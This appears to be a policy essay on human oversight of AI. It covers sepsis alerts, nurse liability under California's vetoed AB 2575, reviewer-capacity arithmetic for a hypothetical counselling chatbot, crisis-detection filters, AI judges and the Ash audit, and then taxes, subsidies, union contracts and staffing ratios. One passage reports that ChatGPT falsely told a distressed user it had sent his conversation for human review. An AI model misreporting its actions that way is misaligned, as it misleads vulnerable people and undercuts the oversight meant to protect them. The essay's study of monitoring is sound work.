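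Even a highly competent reviewer may be unable to detect a problem from individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a system to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses and doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have worked out these rates without collecting results across many patients.

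### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help overseers and recommend using several together. Many add friction, meaning small obstacles that make a person think. A reviewer might have to write down her own answer before she sees the AI's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Writing the answer down first seems the most promising of their proposals, because it works against anchoring and leaves a record of what she thought. Early evidence suggests that people like a system less when it reduces their overreliance, so an employer that chooses software by user ratings might choose the wrong product.

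Having the AI explain its answers is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled analysis. In the 2026 update, AI help improved people's results more, compared with working alone, when the AI explained its answers. But that finding comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in other ways. A persuasive explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

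Training alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less well when researchers planted serious errors in the AI's advice. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped at all.

Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and regularly do the work without AI. These proposals make sense, but the closest thing to a test of practice without AI is the colonoscopy studies, which weren't designed to test it. The Polish doctors still performed about 34 colonoscopies each without AI over three months, and their detection rate on those colonoscopies fell. So occasional unaided work may not protect a skill. It might work better if someone measured the doctors' performance and told them the results.

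There is somewhat better evidence for dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both did the whole task, though the analysis can't prove that the division caused the improvement. The Swedish screening arrangement partly divided the work this way, since software determined how many radiologists read each scan and the radiologists interpreted it.

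An employer can test whether its own reviewers catch errors, without waiting for better studies, by planting some. If a clinic slipped 100 known errors into a therapist's review queue over several months and she caught 70, the clinic could estimate her catch rate at 70%, give or take about nine points. It would have to remove any she missed before they reached a client. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call canaries, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A therapist who expects to lose her job over a bad score has a reason to look for the planted errors and neglect the real ones.

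### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the blamed person shields the system and the company behind it.

A nurse working with the sepsis software could easily end up in this position. Only about one alert in eight was real, so she would soon learn to dismiss them, usually correctly. If she dismissed a real one, the hospital's records would show that the software had warned her. If the software gave no alert while a patient deteriorated, the records would show that a qualified nurse had been there and not stepped in. An investigator could blame her in both cases without asking whether anyone could have done better with such a tool.

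In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight allow agencies to "adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability for any harms that result". This is a serious objection to a law that requires a human reviewer without any check that review works, because the reviewer may catch few errors but still makes a poor system easier to defend.

The problem has begun to reach professional bodies. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the organisation that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors there have also been referred to their regulator for misusing AI.

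### What AB 2575 would have changed

A California bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from this kind of blame, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Assemblymember Liz Ortega had introduced it after health workers told her that their employers expected them to follow the AI's recommendations. She told Capitol Weekly that this left them in a "double bind", because they took the blame if they followed a wrong recommendation, but their employers might punish them if they overrode it. The nurses' association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

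The bill would have covered clinical decision support systems, which include sepsis alerts. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) summarises the April version, under which hospitals and clinics would have had to tell staff about the system and that they could override it. A nurse could have done so if she judged it right for the patient or necessary to meet the standard of care. The bill would also have barred employers from retaliating against workers who provide patient care, and CalMatters reports that workers could have taken action over retaliation.

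California already bars companies from arguing in lawsuits that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The August text on GovBuddy would also have barred a company that developed, selected or deployed the system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it broke the chain of responsibility. If the sepsis software missed a case, for example, its maker couldn't have escaped liability just because the nurse missed it too. The patient would still have had to prove that the company was at fault, and the nurse could still have been liable for her own mistakes.

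Hospitals thought the bill was unnecessary and went too far. The California Hospital Association said in a letter to state senators, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), that clinicians already keep full oversight of care. In its bill tracker entry, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, it objected that the bill would have barred hospitals from disciplining a worker for an override, even one that harmed a patient. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom had a narrower objection. To decide whether an employer had retaliated, the Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise.

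Both objections have some merit, and a revised bill could address them by dividing the decision between two bodies. The Labor Commissioner would decide whether the employer punished the nurse because of her override. The nursing board, or a panel of independent clinicians, would decide whether a competent nurse could have made the same choice with the information she had. If one could have, the law would protect her even if the patient did badly; otherwise, the hospital could discipline her as it would for any other careless decision.

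The law would also have to protect a nurse who reasonably followed the AI. An earlier version of the bill covered workers who complied with the technology as well as those who overrode it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Without this protection, an unsure nurse might override the AI just because that was legally safer, which could harm patients when the AI was right.

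None of these protections would give her time to think. A hospital can honour her right to override the software and still assign her so many patients that she never uses it. The bill's rule on lawsuits might have helped indirectly by barring hospitals and developers from using a nurse's failure to step in as a defence. They would then have had a financial reason to find out how often nurses in her position catch the errors, and to provide enough staff if nurses were missing too many. Newsom's veto message didn't mention that rule, so legislators could reasonably try to pass it by itself.

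## How can a few people oversee a great many AI interactions?

Even a skilled reviewer can't catch a mistake in a case she never opens. The share of cases that a team can open follows from simple arithmetic:

share reviewed = reviewer time ÷ (number of interactions × minutes per review)

In a hypothetical counselling service, an AI holds 100,000 sessions a day. In 100 of them the user needs a human, for example because he is planning to kill himself. A reviewer takes ten minutes to read a session and has six working hours a day, so she can read 36. Reading every session would take about 2,780 reviewers. If the service had 58, they could read 2.1% of the sessions properly or spend less than 13 seconds on every session. Any of the reviewers could judge any one session, so the only difficulty is the number of sessions.

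Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same limit as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the volume of work times the load per item must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. He points out that an institution learns only from the errors it catches, so it may not notice when it passes the limit. Suppose reviewers at the counselling service find 90 of the 100 people who need help each day. Then sessions double, and the overstretched reviewers find only 45% of the 200 people who now need help. They still find 90 people a day, so the daily reports look the same, but they now miss 110 people instead of 10. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anyone sees a failure.

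If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years, because the load doubles in that time too. Naito therefore wants patent offices, courts and scientific journals to limit how much work comes in, though they can't easily control how much people send them. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

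A counselling company is in a better position because it can spend some of the money it earns from each extra user on reviewers. In Naito's own model, load never overtakes capacity if both grow equally fast. A regulator could require reviewing capacity to keep pace by setting a ratio, such as one reviewer for every 1,700 daily sessions. A company that couldn't find enough reviewers would then have to stop accepting new users.

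### Random sampling

In a random sample, the service picks sessions by lottery and a reviewer reads each one in full. If a share p of all sessions contains a failure, each sampled session has a 1 − p chance of being fine. The chance that all n sampled sessions are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one contains a failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Sampling is good at finding common faults. If the AI gives bad advice in 1% of sessions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an example, and eight or nine reviewers can read that many in a day. For a fault that affects one session in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 sessions to have the same chance of finding an example.

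The service's 58 reviewers can read 2,088 sessions a day. They have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 100 people who need a human, but on average they will find about two, and the other 98 or so will get no help. Two cases are also too few for a good estimate of the total, which could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to nearly 350. After a month of sampling, the service would know the total to within about a quarter.

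The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure she reads. If she notices only 70% of them, p has to be 30% smaller. Utah's monthly samples of Legion's prescription renewals have the same limits. A sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals.

### Sorting cases by stakes

A service that already knows something about its users can do better than picking cases to review at random. It can decide in advance which kinds of case could go most badly wrong, have people read all or most of those, and sample the rest. For a counselling service, the first group might include children, people who have just left a psychiatric hospital and people who have attempted suicide.

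Suppose 3,000 of the daily sessions fall into this group, and they include 40 of the 100 people who need a human. Reading all 3,000 would take about 83 reviewers, who would find those 40 people. If they read a random sample of the same size instead, they would find three. The Swedish breast-screening trial similarly assigned two radiologists to the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

Sorting can't find the other 60 people, whose records contain no warning. It also depends on what users disclose. Someone who has never told anybody about a suicide attempt looks like a low-stakes case, although he may need attention more than most.

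### Automatic escalation

A detector avoids this problem by scoring what the user writes in every session as it happens. It sends sessions that score above a threshold to a reviewer, who decides what to do. Suppose it catches 90% of the people who need a human and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Each day it flags 90 sessions correctly and 1,998 incorrectly. The same 58 reviewers can read all 2,088, so they find 90 people who need a human instead of the two they found by random sampling.

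But only about 4% of the flags are right. People who need help are so rare that the detector wrongly flags far more people (2% of everyone else) than it correctly flags (90% of those who need help). It also misses ten people who need help each day, and the reviewers have no reason to open those sessions.

Much better detectors exist, at least on paper. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested three filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which expressed a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. Most of the team work for the health technology company Verily, which built one of the filters. They also tried the filters on a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm. If the filters made errors at the same rates in the counselling service, the results would look like this:

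| Filter | People found, out of 100 | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector described above | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 58 |
| Verily's, at its rates on the simulated messages | 99 | 799 | 11% | 25 |
| Verily's, at its rates on the second set | 98 | 14,086 | 0.7% | 394 |
| OpenAI's, at its rates on the simulated messages | 42 | 100 | 30% | 4 |
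| NVIDIA's, at its rates on the simulated messages | 76 | 24,376 | 0.3% | 679 |

The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on how many false alarms the filter raises. Verily's filter caught nearly every crisis in both sets of messages, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% on the first set to 14.1% on the second, which would multiply the staff needed by 16. A company that hired based on the first test would have far too few reviewers. OpenAI's filter needs few reviewers because it rarely raises an alarm, but it missed more than half of the crises in the simulated messages, partly because it wasn't designed for all the kinds they included. On the second set, it caught 88%.

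Real sessions would probably be harder for all of these filters, which classified one message at a time. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.8% per message would flag about 15% of harmless 20-message sessions if the errors were independent. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people still have to judge the alerts, even with the best filter.

### How OpenAI escalates conversations

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults who use ChatGPT name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the process works like this:

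1. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT warns him that it may notify his contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. "A small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation.
4. If they think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no quotations from the chat.

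A human reviews every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because the software covers every enrolled user and a person decides whether to send an alert that could embarrass or frighten someone. But the announcement doesn't include the number of reviewers, how many alerts they handle or how often they meet the target.

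NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Spending ten minutes on one conversation from each person would take about 5,600 reviewers working 30 hours a week. The actual workload must be much smaller, since only some users have named a contact and the software forwards only the conversations that seem most serious. Still, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

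Many more people seem to read ChatGPT conversations for a different purpose. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read users' prompts, some very personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) indicates the scale of the work. A contractor who grades a reply's quality is not there to help the person who received it. So a company can truthfully say that humans review its conversations even if very few of those reviewers are looking for users in danger.

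The public results are hard to interpret. In October, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that found failures in a related system, which is meant to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI published this number without any baseline. The referrals could therefore be nearly all the dangerous conversations or a tiny fraction of them.

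According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report would be much more useful than a count of referrals if it included how many conversations software flagged, how many were read by people, how long users waited, how many flags were correct, and an estimate of how many cases the software missed.

### AI that helps the reviewer read

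A company can also shorten each review by having an AI read the flagged session first, summarise it, quote the worrying passages and perhaps criticise the chatbot's replies. The reviewer then checks the quotations and decides. If this cut the time per review from ten minutes to four, the counselling service could handle its 2,088 flags with 24 reviewers. It could instead keep all 58 and lower the detector's threshold. They would then read about 5,200 flagged sessions and probably find some of the ten people the detector now misses.

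OpenAI already uses AI judges to look for faults across millions of conversations. The judges explain what went wrong and quote the evidence, and they found some problems that users apparently could not have noticed. A reviewer can check a quotation quickly, but quotations don't show her what the AI left out. To find out how much that matters, the service could have a second reviewer read a random share of the same sessions in full, without the summary, and count how often the two reach different decisions.

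An AI judge can be consistently wrong. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two automatic ways of checking replies from mental health chatbots. In one, a language model judged the whole reply. In the other, a language model extracted facts from the conversation, and software applied rules that clinicians had helped to write. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 35.4% of 294 conversations, although the judge gave identical verdicts on every repeat of the test.

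Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, the judge marked 55 as still needing one. When asked only whether a resource was present, the same model found one in 54 of those 55. This suggests that an AI assistant should answer narrow questions that a reviewer can verify, and leave the overall judgement to the reviewer. But the rules raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the judge, so neither method is ready to replace a reviewer.

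### An audit of 20,000 sessions with Ash

The most detailed public figures on this kind of review come from Ash, Slingshot AI's counselling chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real sessions, half from September 2025 and half from December. Slingshot employs four of the six researchers.

The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. It is trained to give users a crisis line when they mention suicide or self-harm, and a separate classifier detects signs of risk. To test both, the researchers used a language model to check each session four times for possible cases. It flagged 800 sessions. The classifier had already detected 456 of these, so clinicians read the remaining 344, about one in 58 of all sessions in the sample. They confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of those, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources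 anyway. The three sessions where it failed to do so involved self-harm rather than suicide.

The second safeguard needed the first. The classifier missed 15% of the real cases among the sessions that the judge flagged, even if all 456 of its detections were correct. The audit also used clinicians' time efficiently, because they would have taken longer to find those 80 cases by reading sessions at random.

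Clinicians had to rely on the AI judge to find cases, so the researchers tested the judge too. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 sessions without knowing the judge's conclusions, and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless sessions. Ash had given crisis resources in each of the six.

From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash probably fails to give resources when they are needed in less than 0.5% of all sessions. Only about 1% of sessions involved any such risk, though, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed about half the people who needed it. The 77 successes out of 80 suggest that it does much better than that, but clinicians saw those cases only because the judge had noticed them. A sample several times larger would settle how often Ash fails people at risk.

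Naito objects to using AI to check other AI because someone must then check the checker. That is true, but checking the checker can take much less work than checking every interaction. The clinicians read 600 sessions to test an AI judge that had read 20,000. The main difficulty is that the checker's most important errors are rare, so a small sample may not contain any.

### Audits of overall outcomes

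Some faults, like the sepsis software's low catch rate, show up only across many cases. Suppose a new version of the counselling AI is slightly too agreeable, and the number of users who reach a crisis rises from 100 to 130 per 100,000 sessions. Gaube and colleagues say that longer-term oversight often uses data collected over days or weeks, because its purpose is to prevent future harm.

To audit outcomes, the service chooses something that matters to users and that the AI doesn't report about itself, such as visits to an emergency department or answers to a follow-up survey. It then gives the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users and compares the two groups. With 200,000 sessions in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 100 to 130. The counselling service holds that many sessions in four days, though it might have to wait months for the hospital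 data.

An outcome audit is the only one of these methods that can show whether the whole arrangement, including the reviewers' work, helps people. For instance, a service could randomly vary the detector's threshold to find out whether having reviewers read more sessions prevents harm. But the audit comes too late to help the people whose outcomes it measures. It also misses whatever the service doesn't measure, and users in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer a survey.

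### Detecting hidden failures

A service can use all these methods and still fail without knowing it, most obviously when its AI systems share blind spots. If a detector misses ten of the 100 people and a second AI independently misses one person in ten, only one person gets past both. If the second AI misses the same people as the first, all ten get past both. Two systems that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who invented a code of shapes and colours, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react.

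Standard tests are unlikely to expose such gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 73 queries (0.39%) in the health AI tests it examined mentioned suicidal thoughts. Just nine of these were in tests built around conversations, which is how people use chatbots.

The key number is how many real cases are among the sessions that no AI flagged, but measuring it by random sampling takes a lot of reviewers' time. The counselling service's detector misses ten people among nearly 98,000 unflagged sessions, so reviewers would have to read about 29,000 of those sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one. That would take all 58 of them two weeks. The Ash audit addressed part of the problem with less reading by having clinicians also read sessions that the judge had flagged only once or twice in four readings, where its misses seemed most likely to be.

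A service can also take crises it learned about from other sources, such as families, hospitals or follow-up calls, and check how many its software had flagged. If the software had flagged only 35 out of 50, its true catch rate would probably be closer to 70% than to 90%.

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestions, but when most of its warnings are false alarms, people learn to dismiss them. Each reviewer at the counselling service reads 36 flagged sessions a day, of which one or two are real cases. A reviewer who dismissed all of them would be right 96% of the time. If tired reviewers recognise only 70% of the real cases, the service finds 63 people instead of 90.

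Planted cases would measure the team's catch rate. Two per reviewer per day would give 116 a day, enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points in three days. An equally precise estimate for a single reviewer would take more than five months. The test is therefore much more useful for checking whether the workload is reasonable than for deciding whom to discipline. For example, if the team catches fewer planted cases in the last two hours of a shift, the shift is too long.

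Reviewers may also be busy when the urgent cases arrive. Suppose the counselling service hires 60 reviewers, two more than the daily total requires, and keeps 15 on duty at all times. They can read 2,160 sessions a day, more than the 2,088 that are flagged. But if a third of the flags arrive between ten at night and two in the morning, the reviewers can read only 360 of those 696 by two. A user flagged just before two would wait nearly four hours.

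The average wait over a day would hide much of this. The service should instead report how long the 5% of users who wait longest are waiting during its busiest hours, counting from the message that triggered the flag to a human's decision. It could shorten those waits by moving reviewers to the night shift and by putting the most urgent flags first. Putting urgent flags first depends on the detector's urgency ratings, so people whose cases it rates too low would wait even longer.

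A chatbot can also falsely claim to have called for help. Fortune (2025) reported on Allan Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness who fell into paranoia for about three weeks while talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full record of the chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had passed the conversation on for review. A user who believes this may stop looking for help elsewhere. Overseers can check for this by searching the transcripts for every promise of human review and counting how many have a matching entry in the reviewers' queue.

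### How many users meet a human?

Finding someone in danger is useful only if somebody then responds. If a counsellor spends 45 minutes with each of the 90 people the service finds each day, those conversations take about 68 hours, or the work of 12 counsellors. Reviewers spend 348 hours a day finding those people, about five times as long as the counsellors spend talking with them.

Even this service offers more than the real ones do. OpenAI's reviewers read conversations, but under its published process, only a friend or relative the user has named may get in touch. A user who never named a contact doesn't get even that, and NPR warns that someone in crisis may find the feature hard to set up. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is neither an emergency service nor a substitute for mental health care. The Ash audit counted it as a success when the chatbot gave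 the user crisis resources, and didn't check whether the user then spoke to anyone.

At the counselling service, the other 1,998 people the detector flags each day have some of their most private thoughts read by a stranger who never contacts them. Everyone else's session involves no other human. A perfect detector would flag only 100 sessions, which three reviewers could read, and all 100 people could then talk to a counsellor. But the other 99,900 sessions would still take place without a counsellor.

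## Can taxes, subsidies, contracts and labels keep humans in their roles?

A counselling company that can run nearly all its sessions without a counsellor needs a reason to employ one. If no law reserves the work for humans, the company gains by replacing her whenever:

AI's cost + revenue lost by using AI < worker's cost

Suppose a session costs the company $60 with a counsellor and $1 with an AI, and clients pay $40 less for the AI. Counting the lost revenue, the AI costs the company $41, which is $19 less than the counsellor. To keep her in work, a government or a union could make the AI more expensive, make her cheaper to employ, or increase what the company loses when it sells a session without her. It could also require the company to employ a set number of people.

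### Taxes on workers and machines

Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, but the more careful argument starts from existing taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues say that American tax law taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to automate the work. They rely on a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, which put the effective tax rate on labour at roughly 25% to 34%, and on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Wages are subject to payroll and income taxes, while firms can quickly deduct spending on equipment.

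A tax gap like this can make a firm choose the more wasteful option. Suppose tax takes 30% of what a firm spends on a worker and 5% of what it spends on a machine. Someone who would do a job for $70 after tax costs the firm $100. A machine that uses $90 of resources costs it just under $95. The firm saves about $5 by buying the machine, even though the machine uses $20 more in resources than the worker would have accepted in pay.

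Acemoglu and his co-authors estimated in 2020 that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. The 2026 proposal is simpler. It would tax hiring and training workers at the same marginal rate as investing in equipment or software.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, objected to Gates's proposal, arguing that robots create wealth and that there is no good reason to single them out from other labour-saving inventions such as word processors. A tax could discourage useful software such as the Swedish breast-screening system, which saved radiologists' time and helped them find more cancers. Tax authorities would also struggle to distinguish software that writes a therapist's notes from software that replaces her, since one language model can do both. Charging firms for each worker they displace would not solve this, because a start-up that never employed a counsellor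 would owe nothing.

The objection largely doesn't apply to equal taxation, which removes an advantage that machines already have. Equal taxation is a good idea whether or not it keeps people in valued roles, but it probably wouldn't keep many. Companies mostly rent AI and pay by use, and they can deduct those payments immediately, as they do wages. The tax rules on equipment therefore affect them only indirectly, through what AI companies spend on data centres.

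Plausible tax changes are also too small to close the $19 gap. A tax on the $1 AI session would have to be 1,900%. Abolishing the employer's share of payroll tax, which is 7.65% of most wages, would cut the counsellor's cost by only about $4. It would cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it for jobs that AI was not about to take. Taxes can tip a close decision, but few decisions are close when AI does the job for a sixtieth of the price.

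### Governments as customers

Of the nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, public spending on health and education looks more useful for keeping humans in their roles. Government insurance programmes pay for 43% of American health care, and public money makes up 92% of spending on schools. The economists want governments to set goals for AI that supports teachers and health workers, buy tools that meet those goals, and perhaps adjust what public insurance pays for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. As a precedent, they cite a 2009 law that offered hospitals money for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records then rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

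An insurer can change the revenue term directly, for example by paying $100 for a session with a counsellor and $20 for one with an AI. Using the AI then loses the company $80 in revenue, which brings the total cost of using it to $81. The counsellor costs $60, so she keeps the work without a ban on AI. The insurer would have to define a session carefully, or the company might bill the human rate for one in which a counsellor appeared for two minutes. It would also have to keep paying five times as much for a human when its budget was tight.

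Two of the economists' other proposals would affect particular roles in less obvious ways. The first is to create legal frameworks that give workers ownership of their capabilities, because firms increasingly train AI on the work of their own expert employees. If a counsellor could charge for the use of her transcripts, the AI would be more expensive, although the company might pay her once and use the result for years. The second is to loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse practitioner with good software could do some of what only doctors may do now. This would keep a human in the role, but a different and cheaper one, and doctors' associations have resisted such changes for decades.

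### Paying newsrooms to employ reporters

To make journalists cheaper to employ, California's Community NEWS Act (AB 2222) gives local news organisations a tax credit for each journalist they employ from 2027 to 2031. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism* (2026), the credit is refundable, so an outlet that owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash. This matters for nonprofit newsrooms and unprofitable papers.

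Under the tax credit described in the California Franchise Tax Board's *Local News Outlet Refundable Tax Credit*, an outlet gets $20,000 for each of its first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each one after that, provided they also worked there full-time the year before. A newsroom with eight such journalists would receive $145,000 a year. It would get another $15,000 for adding a full-time position and $7,500 for each part-time journalist. Full-time means at least 30 hours a week for more than half the year, at a salary equivalent to $35,000 or more.

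*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, the organisation behind the bill, as saying that the credit "literally changes the math of automation", because an outlet that replaces its reporters loses the money. He is right, but a newsroom that dismisses one of its eight reporters loses only $15,000, not $145,000.

Suppose that reporter costs $80,000 a year, including benefits. With the credit she costs $65,000. The credit saves her job only if the AI and the revenue lost by using it would together cost between $65,000 and $80,000:

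| AI's cost | Revenue lost | Total | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | Keep her | Keep her |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | Replace her | Keep her |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | Replace her | Replace her |

The state pays $15,000 for a job that was safe anyway if readers would desert the paper without the journalist, and $15,000 is too little to save the job if they would hardly notice she had gone. As AI improves, readers notice less, so newsrooms move down the table while the credit stays the same size. The incentive is stronger in newsrooms of five or fewer, which lose $20,000 for each dismissal. Many outlets are that small, since the Board estimates that California has about 2,600 journalists at roughly 600 local news organisations, or about four each.

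The Board expects the credit to cost about $40 million in 2027. If it saved the jobs of 260 journalists, a tenth of the total, each job saved would cost about $154,000 a year, nearly twice what the reporter costs. That looks like poor value if the aim is to prevent automation. However, one in three California newsrooms has closed since 2005 (Lathan 2026, *Newsom signs first-in-the-nation law to bolster struggling local news organizations*). For a paper close to shutting down, $145,000 could save all eight jobs, and I suspect this will matter more than any single decision about software. The state recovers the money by ending a tax deduction for some executive pay above $1 million.

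The credit is easy to administer, and a newsroom can claim it however much AI it buys. But the definition of a journalist includes people who edit or publish local news, so an outlet could have AI write everything from press releases and meeting transcripts and keep eight people to check it. The outlet must produce original coverage, but the Board's summary mentions no requirement that a human attend the council meeting. The credit would then preserve eight jobs and some checking, but it would not keep a reporter at the meeting, whom the council might worry about.

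Peck (2026), in *California invests in local news*, reports that Governor Newsom wants to change the credit so that it does not subsidise hedge funds, some of which own newspaper chains. Legislators should also change how the state measures success. The Board must report how many taxpayers claim the credit and how much they receive, but those figures would look just as good if the credit saved no jobs. New York, Illinois and New Mexico have similar credits. Rebuild Local News' *Historic Local News Coalition of National, State Organizations Urge Gov. Newsom* describes early results in Illinois as promising, but the organisation sponsored the California bill and so is not neutral. Comparing newsroom staffing in states with and without a credit would provide much better evidence.

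### Contracts for writers and actors

Unions can also make it less profitable to replace people with AI, without spending public money. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 let studios use AI but provided that AI-generated text did not count as literary material. Studios normally pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio could have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The contract gave that writer the same pay and credit as one who had started from scratch, so generating the draft no longer saved the studio much. Studios also had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material, and couldn't require them to use AI.

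The actors' contract of the same year covered digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. A studio needed an actor's consent to make one. If it used the replica in the production she was working on, it had to pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. A studio that used a replica for ten days of her work at $1,200 a day would still owe her $12,000, so it would save nothing on her wages. The rule protects her income, but the studio can still use the replica instead of having her perform.

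To use a wholly synthetic performer, the studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. There was no obvious actor to pay, so the contract protected actors least when AI replaced them completely.

Contracts also cover few people, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Unions also have to defend their gains each time a contract expires. The writers won theirs by striking for nearly five months, at a time when studios could not make good television without them. If software could write scripts that viewers liked as much, a strike would cost the studios far less. Unions in other fields therefore have a reason to bargain over AI before it can do the work.

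A union can bargain early only if it knows what the employer plans to buy. AB 2656 would have required California's public employers to give a union 45 days' written notice before they developed, bought or used generative AI to do work within its members' jobs. An association of police officers sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656* (2026). The bill would not have limited or prohibited any use of AI, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2656* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

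Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (2026), a commentary by lawyers for public employers, gives examples of AI systems that might be delayed, including one that spots wildfires before anyone calls the emergency services and one that halves the time to process a building permit. A 45-day delay matters little for a permit system that takes a year to buy. It could matter for a wildfire detector in August, but an exemption for emergencies would deal with that. The notice would have been most useful before the employer signed with a supplier, when the employer could still agree to keep staff without having wasted any money.

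### Counting nurses

California's hospitals have followed a stricter kind of rule since 2004. They must have at least one licensed nurse for every two patients in intensive care, and one for every five on a general medical or surgical ward. A ward with 30 patients must therefore have six nurses, and the hospital can't save money by replacing one of them with software, however good it is.

A staffing ratio also influences who benefits when software saves time. Over a 12-hour shift, a nurse with five patients has 144 minutes for each. Suppose 48 of those minutes go to paperwork and new software halves that. Each nurse could then care for six patients, and without a ratio, a ward of 30 patients could manage with five nurses instead of six. With the ratio, the ward keeps all six nurses, and each patient can have 24 more minutes of a nurse's attention. The therapists whose clinic bought note-taking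 software had no ratio to protect them in this way.

Which nurses count towards the ratio matters as much as the number. In California, nurses count only while they are providing direct care, so a manager in an office doesn't count. A nurse in a control room supervising an AI that monitors 60 patients presumably wouldn't either. If regulators changed the definition to include such nurses, a hospital could meet the ratio with nobody at the bedside.

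Evidence on whether minimum nurse-to-patient ratios make patients safer is mixed. After Queensland, Australia, introduced minimum staffing in 2016, researchers found fewer deaths in the hospitals it covered, and shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. But a 2012 study of California's law found that staffing rose without persuasive evidence that patients were safer. Someone who values a nurse's presence for its own sake would count the extra staffing as a success even if patients were no safer. A similar minimum number of teachers per pupil would provide the staffing rule that California's AB 2148 lacks.

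### Telling workers about AI layoffs

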